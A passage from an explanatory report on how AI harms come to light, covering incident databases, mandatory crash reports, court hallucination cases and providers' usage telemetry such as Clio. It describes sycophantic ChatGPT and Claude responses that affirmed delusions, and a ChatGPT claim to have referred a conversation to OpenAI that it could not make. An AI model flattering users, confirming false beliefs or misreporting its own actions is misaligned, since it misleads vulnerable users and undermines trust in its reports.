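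The recent contents of the AI Incident Database fit this description. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, groups the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026:

| Theme | New incidents |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political influence and manipulation | 25 |
| Errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records | 19 |
| Self-driving cars, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
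| Sexual deepfakes | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, delusions, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Policing, the military and automated decisions by institutions | 8 |
| Employment, pricing and other economic harms | 5 |

Many of the 19 errors in formal records are invented citations in court documents. The five economic entries cover algorithmic pricing and rent-setting, the scoring of job applicants, and disputes over layoffs and worker replacement. None involves an employer who relied on an assistant's bad advice about notice periods.

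Atherton, an editor of the database, warns against reading these groups as frequencies. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and searched back through the local Albanian-language press, which had already reported the incidents. A similar search might find as many in any other small country, which will look safe in the database until someone searches.

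Slow harms are hard to record even when journalists cover them. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors could not say exactly when the incident began or ended, or whether each family's ordeal should be a separate entry. Simon Mylius, a researcher working to classify the database's entries, told Booth that losses of privacy and rights, and the effects of misinformation, are less obvious in any single incident but add up to significant harm.

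Media attention also changes over time. Booth reports that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the 2024 total. Atherton attributes part of this increase to greater media scrutiny of AI. According to the OECD's page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which suggests that growth in coverage explains much of the rise in the OECD's count. Its paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* therefore sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which measures how attention shifts between harms.

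A summary of news reports can itself become news. In February 2026 Atherton published an earlier roundup, which stated that deepfake-enabled fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* reported that such fraud was taking place on an industrial scale, and its headline attributed the finding to a study. Abraham and colleagues, some of whom work on the database, cite the episode as a warning that the public readily treats informal summaries of news reports as research.

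### Who the recorded victims are

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed analysis of recorded harms from generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video. It covers 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC, and leaves out the OECD's monitor because no person reviews its entries. Two researchers read every incident and recorded who was harmed, what the harm was and what had gone wrong. When a report did not say whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case.

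Most of the incidents harmed somebody who had not used the system. The dismissed employee was one such person, but few of the other cases resemble hers. Malicious use was the most common cause, present in 198 incidents, or about 40%. In typical cases, people used deepfakes to steal money by impersonating an executive, fabricate a politician's statements or put a woman's face in pornography. Another 80 incidents involved AI where people expected human work, such as AI-generated stories sent to a magazine. False statements by the system itself contributed to only 56 incidents, or 11%, although they were the most common cause of harm to users.

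An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI had found the opposite, that most harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which makes it easy to produce material aimed at others. That is plausible, but differences in which harms get reported must also contribute. Deepfakes circulate in public and their victims have reason to object, while a person who gets bad tax advice in a private conversation may pay too much for years without knowing it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that incident databases miss cumulative harms, and that people who use AI at work without permission may hide it. The 40% therefore covers only harms that journalists find out about, and is not evidence that malicious use causes more harm than mistakes do.

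### Testing the database against mandatory reports

Self-driving cars are a rare case where a tracker can be checked against a fuller record. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the self-driving entries in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

The database gained between zero and four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship, so the database was also a poor guide to when things were getting worse. Journalists often report late, so the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a delay of two months, and it was not statistically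 significant.

Low counts explain some of the weak correlation. Suppose California averaged eight collisions a month, with a variance of 20, and journalists covered one in 13 at random. The database would then be an unbiased sample, but the expected correlation would still be only about 0.4 because of chance. These figures are invented, but they suggest that low counts alone would not produce a correlation as weak as 0.123. The two series also cover somewhat different events. The database includes Teslas under human supervision and a few cars outside California, while the state's reports include bumps too minor for newspapers to cover.

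The researchers then asked whether the database could at least reveal what stage a risk had reached. They defined six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", and assigned each month to one according to the level and recent trend of the count. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the greatest agreement possible:

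κ = (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 would mean complete agreement, and 0.062 is barely better than chance. The database contained no self-driving incidents in 54% of months, so the method classed those months as having no evidence of harm. According to the paper, companies had reported at least one collision in each of those months.

An analysis of abrupt changes gave a similar result. California's reports showed five shifts in the number of collisions, but the database showed only two of them. The missing shifts included one in April 2020, early in the pandemic, and another in August 2023.

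Reading the articles worked better than counting them. Using the database alone, the researchers identified three turning points in California: the first incident with a Waymo car in February 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise by June 2022, and the October 2023 accident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, after which the company left the market. This was an easy test because they already knew the industry and the outcome, but it shows that a database too incomplete for statistics can still contain useful evidence about particular events.

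Few AI incidents are easier for the news to cover than self-driving car collisions, which happen in public and involve conspicuous vehicles that everybody can see use AI. A tracker that records so few of these collisions in California is unlikely to record a larger share of the harms from private conversations with AI.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to use trackers without relying on their counts. An analyst first asks a four-part question, abbreviated to SORT: among these subjects (S) with this opportunity for harm (O), how many risk events (R) occur in this timeframe (T)? The table shows their question about chatbots and self-harm beside an invented one about dismissals.

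| Part | Chatbots and self-harm | Notice periods |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between US users and chatbots | Conversations between small employers and an assistant |
| Opportunity | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The employer asks how much notice the law requires |
| Risk event | The chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them | The assistant gives too short a period |
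| Timeframe | Per year | Per year |

The first two parts define the exposure and the third defines the harm. The analyst estimates each separately for two periods, using direct measurements if they exist, then combinations of partial sources, then experts' guesses. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst declines to give an estimate. Changes in exposure and in harm per unit of exposure then place the question in one of four trajectories:

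| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating: act urgently | Mitigating: keep monitoring |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating: protect the people still affected | Receding: continue what works |

A question counts as unclassifiable if the evidence cannot settle it in either direction. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams both fall into this category because attackers do not report how many attempts they make.

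The researchers first searched the trackers for incidents involving chatbots and self-harm. The OECD's monitor returned eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database returned two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but only six of the 12 were individual cases. Of the others, three were safety tests and three were broader stories.

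Two of those broader stories show how much a few entries can change the counts. The researchers had a language model estimate how many harms each entry represented. It counted two harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost the whole increase came from an article about chatbot personas that appeared to promote harm and another about OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. One of the largest figures in the tracker therefore came from usage data that OpenAI had chosen to publish.

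The researchers' estimates, described earlier, were 2.4 million unsafe conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Comparing these with the one and three cases from the OECD's monitor does not give an underreporting rate, because the two sources cover different things. The monitor's cases are mostly suicides and acts of self-harm, whereas the estimates cover conversations in which a chatbot gave a bad response, whatever the user did next. Nobody knows how many of those conversations led to injury.

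The harm estimate rose about 1.7 times and exposure rose 3 times, so harm per conversation changed by a factor of

1.7 / 3 ≈ 0.57

It therefore fell by a little over 40%, which makes the trajectory "mitigating", though that label doesn't measure how much harm there is. (The paper prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its result of 0.55 is about right.)

Counting by calendar year can also hide a recent improvement. The researchers assumed that 0.15% of weekly users have such conversations, a figure OpenAI had published for ChatGPT, and that chatbots had about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They put the share of bad responses at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These assumptions imply about 31,000 unsafe conversations a week in January 2024 and 29,000 in December 2025, even though the annual total rose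 by two-thirds. All of the improvement came in the last five months of 2025.

Those shares of bad responses are the weakest part of the estimate. They come from OpenAI's tests of its models on conversations it chose for their difficulty, and OpenAI says the results do not represent ordinary traffic. Applying them to every conversation about suicide or self-harm probably exaggerates the harm considerably. If the true rates were a tenth as high in both years, there would have been 240,000 unsafe conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The ratio of 0.57 would not change, because the same error in both years cancels out.

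It would not cancel if the difficult conversations improved more than the ordinary ones, which is quite likely when a company uses such tests to guide its work. If chatbots had mishandled 6% of ordinary conversations in both years, harm per conversation would not have fallen, but the method would have shown progress that happened only in the tests. The 60% for early 2024 is also partly a guess, since OpenAI published no results for the models before GPT-4o.

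Mengesha and colleagues accept that some harms are too diffuse or private for incident reports, giving chatbots and self-harm as an example, and recommend surveys and data from providers for these. They say their method will not discover new kinds of harm, because the analyst has to know what to ask. Somebody would have to suspect the wrong answer about notice periods before writing the question in the table.

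### The case for using news reports

The trackers' editors do not claim to measure how common AI harms are. Atherton told Booth that all the world's reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people who experience these harms, and that only some of it reaches the database. The editors argue that news is still one of the best public sources, and that nobody can fix failures without a record of them. Official reports are a limited alternative, because the European and Californian reporting duties cover only severe events and neither law requires the authorities to publish the reports they receive.

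Paeth and colleagues add that incident reports are still worth collecting when information is missing. Investigators of aircraft accidents and computer break-ins also begin with incomplete facts, and both fields have learned much from shared records. Even a mandatory system would have gaps, because a company may not have kept logs of what its AI did.

The comparison with aviation is limited, however, because crash investigators can examine the wreckage and the flight recorder, while the AI Incident Database relies largely on news articles. Richards and colleagues conclude that the database falls short of its original aim of helping engineers avoid one another's mistakes, since these articles seldom explain what went wrong technically. The editors tried to add the missing information by recording public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of the incidents added since that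 effort began had one. Booth reports that the AI's developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. Richards and colleagues find the database more useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers behave after a failure.

The sources are also becoming more varied. Of the five entries on the database's front page on 16 November 2026, only one cited a news article. The others cited notices from a research organisation, a Slovenian medical association, a Japanese city and a New York hospital. All four bodies had discovered that AI was involved and had a reason to tell the public. The owner of the twelve-person firm may never learn that the assistant was wrong, and would have little reason to publicise the mistake.

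## How harms from everyday assistants came to light

Most mistakes by everyday assistants probably stay private. The harms that became public usually did so because many people saw the same fault at once, or because someone had a reason to check the work.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first post-mortem of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The second post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

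Users soon began posting screenshots. In one that spread widely, ChatGPT praised a joke business plan to sell excrement on a stick and suggested investing $30,000 in it. In another, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, and ChatGPT congratulated them. A complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, quotes the line "You are divine and chosen". Some people deliberately tried to make ChatGPT misbehave in this way, a practice Dai and colleagues describe as informal red teaming.

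OpenAI watched usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days by OpenAI's dates, though Dai and colleagues put it at around a week.

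Before the release, OpenAI had put the update through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers thought its behaviour slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
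| A/B test | A small group of users' ratings, preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk, and some were researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company's release process covered neither subject. The company gave more weight to good quantitative results than to a few experts' unease. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block future releases, even if the evidence was only qualitative.

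Flattery can also improve the metrics used to judge a model. People often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, and the update had added these ratings to the model's training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. User approval therefore probably helped cause the sycophancy, and then made the sycophantic model look like an improvement in the A/B test. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that people who tried the flattering version were also more likely to return to it daily. Daily use may rise because a product is useful or because people are becoming dependent on it, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

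Complaints exposed the fault in this GPT-4o update quickly because conditions were unusually good. Everybody received the update within two days and could compare it with the ChatGPT they had used the week before. Anyone could reproduce the fault with a single prompt, and the results were funny or alarming enough to share. Dai and colleagues point out that social media reveals only problems that can go viral, while other serious faults may affect few users or make dull posts. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year. If another of them had made answers about employment law slightly worse, shared screenshots probably would not have exposed the problem.

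### Delusions that took weeks to surface

A problem that developed more slowly continued after OpenAI restored the old version. Some people who talked to ChatGPT for days or weeks came to believe that they had made a great discovery, were in contact with a higher intelligence or were living in a simulation. According to *The New York Times*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a flurry of puzzling emails from users in March 2025, the month before the update. The users wrote to say that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe, not to complain about it.

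The public accounts came largely from people close to the users. In spring 2025 a 27-year-old teacher started a Reddit thread about her partner, who believed that ChatGPT was giving him the answers to the universe. Other people replied with similar stories about their own families. *Rolling Stone* reported on the thread on 4 May. The teacher told the magazine that her partner had first used ChatGPT to organise his day and had developed this belief within four or five weeks.

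In June *The New York Times* reported that ChatGPT had encouraged Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, to give up prescribed medication and see less of other people. His crisis began in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

The case of Allan Brooks is better documented, because he gave reporters the whole transcript. Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain the number pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, he became convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that threatened the security of the internet. He asked more than 50 times whether this was real, and ChatGPT kept assuring him that it was. He began to recover after he asked Google's Gemini about the theory and it replied that the theory was very unlikely to be true.

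Brooks then tried to report what had happened. ChatGPT told him that it had referred the conversation to OpenAI for review, but the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler analysed the transcript and found that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff and at first received automated replies. *The New York Times* published his story in August, more than two months after he had recovered.

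In such cases, usually only the user sees the conversation, and they don't think it harmful while the delusion lasts. A partner may notice a change in behaviour but still has to find out what the person has been reading. Some families complained to the Federal Trade Commission, which did not publish their complaints. The Reddit thread was more effective because people with similar stories could find one another there and reporters could find families to interview.

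These accounts cannot show whether ChatGPT caused the delusions. Some of the people affected had earlier psychiatric diagnoses, and people who are becoming psychotic have long built delusions around the technology of their time. But a chatbot that assures someone dozens of times that a false belief is true at least makes the belief harder to give up.

In its second post-mortem, OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. These conversations took place on the company's own service.

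### Errors in front of a checker

Mistakes in court filings are more likely to be noticed, since the opposing lawyer has a reason to check the citations and a judge can look them up in minutes. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about such errors. It mainly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It therefore omits false citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer quietly corrected before the judge ruled.

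Around May 2025 the database held 129 cases from 12 countries, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By April 2026 Charlotin had identified 1,352. The legal-AI company Vaquill put the total on 10 October 2026 at 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States. Charlotin added just over 30 cases in May 2025 and an average of about 140 a month between April and October 2026. Wider use and more alert judges could explain the rise even if models now invent fewer citations.

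Courts also miss some invented citations. In a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge issued an order, prepared by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two nonexistent cases. The appeal court discovered this in 2025 because the wife had appealed. In Mississippi, a federal judge found AI-generated errors in both sides' briefs and removed all four lawyers from the case, according to Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs*.

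Invented citations are also unusually easy to check, because it only takes looking up whether the case exists. The other side may not notice when an assistant misreads a real judgment or overlooks the client's best argument, and it has no reason to point out a missed argument. A database of 2,184 cases, mostly about invented citations, therefore cannot show how good the rest of the legal work was.

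An invented reference also exposed errors in a report that the consultancy Deloitte had written for the Australian government. The report, which cost about A$440,000, reviewed a computer system used to penalise welfare recipients. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published it in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of and attributed it to a colleague of his. He found about 20 errors, including a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and the *Australian Financial Review* reported them in August. A corrected version appeared in October with a disclosure that GPT-4o had been used. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, while the department maintained that the recommendations were sound.

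The department had paid for the report and published it without noticing the errors. They were discovered only because the report was public and a reader knew the supposed author of the nonexistent book. Consultants write many reports that only the client sees, and clients who hire consultants for their expertise may not be able to spot such mistakes easily.

Tribunals often see mistakes by people who have no lawyer. Inland Fireworks, a company in Parkes, New South Wales, wanted to challenge notices under which the state's workplace safety regulator had seized A$80,000 worth of imported fireworks. It asked ChatGPT how to lodge an application, and ChatGPT gave it a wrong email address. The company sent the application there on 3 December, one day before the deadline, and received no message that delivery had failed.

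The state's Industrial Relations Commission refused to treat the application as valid or to allow more time, according to Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address*, an entry in a register of AI incidents. Commissioner Julian Arndt called the case "a fairly straightforward demonstration of the risk" of trusting a chatbot without checking. The company also faces an estimated bill of more than A$100,000 for destroying the fireworks. The first report appeared on 2 December 2026, about a year or more after the mistake.

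ChatGPT's part in this went on record because the company had to explain why its application never arrived. Its use also came to light in an Australian case that resembles the invented dismissal. A business owner used ChatGPT to write an email to an employee about removing her position. The email invited her to discuss other roles, but the commissioner concluded from its wording that the owner had made his decision before consulting her. The owner replied that English was not his first language and that the email did not necessarily convey what he meant.

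Employees also take legal advice from chatbots. In *Mr Branden Deysel v Electra Lift Co* (2025), an Australian worker challenged his dismissal at the Fair Work Commission about two and a half years after it happened. He confirmed that he had used ChatGPT to prepare the application, which did not address what he needed to prove. An article on the legal-news site Mondaq suggests that poor advice about the merits of the claim may have led or encouraged him to bring it.

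Each of these people had to explain a filing or an email. But an employer who gave an employee too little notice pay can settle the matter by paying the difference, and would gain nothing by mentioning the AI assistant.

### Why known errors seem to surface quickly

Cases that have come to light give a misleading idea of how long errors stay hidden. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1635* concerns a couple who hiked up Mount Misen in Japan to see the sunset, planning to take the ropeway back down. ChatGPT had allegedly given 5:30 pm as the last departure, but the ropeway had stopped running by the time they reached the top. They learned of the mistake within hours, whereas an employer who gives employees too little notice on an assistant's advice may repeat the mistake for years.

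Suppose that assistants made 100 harmful errors exactly one year ago. Half of them come to light within a week. The other half have a constant chance of coming to light at any moment, with an average delay of five years. The share of these slow errors that surfaces within the first year is

1 − e^(−1/5) ≈ 18%

That is nine of the 50 slow errors. Anyone who collected the known cases today would have 50 fast ones and nine slow ones, and would conclude that 85% of errors surface within a week, when the true share is half. The collection would also leave out errors that never surface, and case histories cannot show how many of those there are.

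The same problem affects explanations of why a harm came to light. Funny screenshots very likely helped expose the April update, but measuring how much they helped would require comparing it with equally harmful updates that produced no such screenshots, and nobody has a list of those.

### What turns up when somebody looks

A few surveys and tests cover settings where nobody routinely checks an assistant's work. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 57% said they had hidden this and presented its output as their own. Two-thirds said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. In a Microsoft survey published that October, 71% of British employees said they had used AI tools at work that their employer had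 not approved.

Microsoft sells the approved alternative, so it had an interest in a high figure. But some employees will not admit in a survey to breaking the rules. The 56% also leaves out people whose mistakes nobody has noticed, and those who never check the output are the least likely to notice them.

Managers also use chat assistants for decisions about people. In June 2025 the careers website Resume Builder surveyed 1,342 American managers online, and six in ten said they used AI to make decisions about their staff. Of these, 64% used it in deciding on dismissals, and about half relied mainly on ChatGPT. More than one in five often let the AI decide without human input. Such a survey is weak evidence of exact shares, but the AI Act's drafters regarded this kind of use as high-risk.

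In a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus*, An, Huang and colleagues tested how five models treat job applicants by having them score about 361,000 invented CVs. They assigned names and work histories at random, so differences in qualifications could not explain the results. The models gave women higher scores than comparable men and Black men lower scores. At a given cut-off, these differences changed a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

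With a gap of two points, 20 of every 1,000 applicants in the disadvantaged group would miss out on a job offer they would otherwise have received. None of the 1,000 could tell from a rejection letter whether they were among the 20. The researchers detected the gap only because they assigned the names at random and compared average scores across a very large number of CVs. A small employer who pastes 30 CVs into an assistant could not detect it even by checking every score. The tested models are out of date, so the size and direction of the gap may have changed.

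Social workers write case notes that can affect whether a child stays with their parents. In 2024 the information commissioner of the Australian state of Victoria described how a child protection worker had used ChatGPT to draft a court report. The court report presented a doll as a sign that the parents provided suitable toys, although the father had reportedly used it for sexual purposes. The error did not change the court's decision. When the worker's department reviewed other cases from the same unit, it found 100 with signs that staff might have used ChatGPT. Almost 900 of the department's employees, about 13%, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023.

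The court was much less able to check the report than it is to check citations. No database could show that a description of a doll was wrong, and only someone who knew the family's history would notice what the report had missed.

Approved tools can make similar mistakes. In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reported on social workers at 17 councils that used AI to transcribe and summarise meetings. One social worker said that an AI-written record had indicated suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any. The social worker had been at the meeting and could correct the record, but a colleague who took over the case six months later would have had only the notes.

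Small firms are probably the hardest setting to examine, because the owner often asks the question, reads the answer and acts on it alone. In a 2025 US Chamber of Commerce survey, 58% of small businesses said they used generative AI. Such surveys measure how many firms use it but not whether the advice they received was right.

Tests with known answers give some idea of how often assistants are wrong. Tech.co's *AI Gone Wrong* describes one by the financial-technology firm Saturn, which put 121 financial questions to 18 models. Models including ChatGPT and Claude gave inaccurate advice 57% of the time. Their errors included wrong calculations, overlooked tax changes and made-up rules. Saturn chose the questions, and newer models may do much better. The test also didn't measure how often users ask questions that hard.

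In November 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? published a test of six AI tools on 40 everyday questions about money, law, health and travel. In one question, the testers deliberately gave the annual tax-free savings allowance as £25,000 instead of £20,000 and asked how to invest it. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules.

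## What providers' usage data has shown

Which? and Saturn had to write their own questions to find out how often assistants give bad advice, but the companies that run the assistants already hold users' real questions and the answers they received. Usage telemetry is the data a provider collects about how people use its AI, and four kinds matter here. Messages show what the user asked and what the assistant replied. Ratings, usually given with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, show whether the user liked the reply. Account history connects one person's conversations over time and can reveal many accounts behaving alike. Automated labels come from classifiers, which are programs that read a conversation and mark it as, for example, a request for malware or a sign of suicidal thoughts.

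These records can contain evidence of a user in distress, a bad response or a resulting harm, and any of the three can occur without the others. A suicidal user may get an excellent answer. The owner of the twelve-person firm was calm, but got a wrong answer about notice periods and harmed an employee who had never used the assistant. A provider can see distress if the user writes about it, and can see every response, although it may not recognise a bad one. Harm is harder to see because it usually happens after the conversation ends or to somebody else.

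### Sorting conversations with Clio

Providers have too many conversations for people to read one by one. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, built a system called Clio that has language models do most of the reading (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

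Suppose the owner had asked Claude about the dismissal. A model would first read the conversation and answer a set question, such as what task the user wanted done. The answer might be "explain notice periods and draft a dismissal letter". Clio would convert this answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, would use the embedding to group the answer with similar ones. A model would read a sample from the group and write a title and summary for the group. Clio would then arrange its thousands of groups into a hierarchy, which staff can browse on a map and colour by features such as language or how often Claude refused.

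Four safeguards protect users' privacy. The model leaves private details out of each conversation's description and each group's summary. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. Another model then reads the finished summaries and removes any that still contain private information, including anything that would identify a business of about 15 people, such as the owner's firm.

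The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so cost is hardly an obstacle to frequent runs.

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check. Anthropic can then trace results to accounts, and a small number of authorised staff may read flagged conversations. In one case, Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam. Anthropic also ran Clio after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer, because the company could not predict every way people might misuse that ability.

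Clio can also check other classifiers. The researchers had a model score how worrying each conversation was. The average score for each group of conversations had a correlation of 0.71 with how often Anthropic's existing safety classifiers flagged that group. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged requests for help with a CV or with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

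Clio sorts conversations by topic, which doesn't show whether the answers were right. Anthropic could use it to learn how many people ask about dismissing staff, which would supply the exposure figure that complaint systems lack. To find the wrong notice period, an analyst would have to think to ask what period Claude gave in each conversation, then compare the answers with the law. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio misses rare events, cannot prove that a pattern is absent, and doesn't show what users do after a conversation.

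Later work has focused on privacy. Clio's safeguards passed the researchers' own audit of 5,000 conversations but have no mathematical guarantee. *Urania* (2025) describes a similar system with such a guarantee, called differential privacy, which limits how much any single conversation can affect the published result. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could extract private information from Clio's summaries. Stronger privacy protection tends to hide small groups of conversations first, which makes new or local harms harder to detect because they initially appear in few conversations.

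OpenAI publishes totals by type of use. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice has become the largest category, with 28.1% of requests. This category is far too broad to measure exposure to any particular harm. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) explains that the data cover only individual plans, and the published Clio results also leave out business customers. Business owners who use a personal account for work would still be counted.

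### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed published search for harm in a provider's own data. The study used Clio to analyse 1,499,397 randomly chosen consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for disempowerment, which it defines as a person coming to hold less accurate beliefs, making value judgments that are not really their own, or acting against their values.

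Anthropic illustrates all three with a user who asks whether their partner is being manipulative. If Claude agrees without question, the user's beliefs may become less accurate. If it tells them to put self-protection before communication, it may displace a value they hold. If it drafts a confrontational message and they send it unchanged, they may do something they later regret.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation was of a kind that could disempower the user. They call a case "actualized" when the user's own words suggest that this happened. Disempowerment potential comes closest to identifying bad responses, although the ratings for values and actions depend at least as much on what the user asks Claude to decide as on Claude's response.

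A small model first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, about 7% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one from "none" to "severe" for the three kinds of potential. It also rated four amplifying factors, which are circumstances that might make disempowerment more likely but aren't disempowering in themselves. The table gives the approximate rates among all conversations.

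| Rating | What "severe" means | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |
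| Factor: vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Factor: attachment | The user's identity is bound up with Claude | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Factor: reliance | The user cannot get through the day without Claude | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Factor: authority projection | The user submits to Claude as a master or god | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

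About 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations had severe potential for reality distortion. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations each day.

In some of the severe cases, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to tell users that intelligence agencies were stalking them or that they were prophets. In others, it wrote every message in a courtship and specified how many hours to wait before sending the next one. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, as did about 5% of those about health, but fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up some 40% of the total.

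The reliability of these rates depends on the model that did the rating. One person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare with the model's. The two matched exactly in 74% of cases and were within one level of each other in 96%. Agreement within one level is a loose test, because on a four-level scale a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The boundary between moderate and severe matters most here. Moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe, so if the model wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those cases would make up about half of the severe total.

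In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the initial filter also discarded about 12% of those that the full rating would have marked as moderate or severe on at least one scale. Some conversations in which the user had ordered Claude to call them "Master" were mislabelled as authority projection. The researchers say their figures give a broad picture and are not precise estimates.

Flattery was the most common way in which Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, while outright invention was rare. That may partly be because emphatic agreement with a claim about government surveillance is easier for a model to detect in a transcript than a wrong notice period, such as four weeks instead of six. To detect that error, the rating model would need more accurate legal knowledge than the model that gave the advice.

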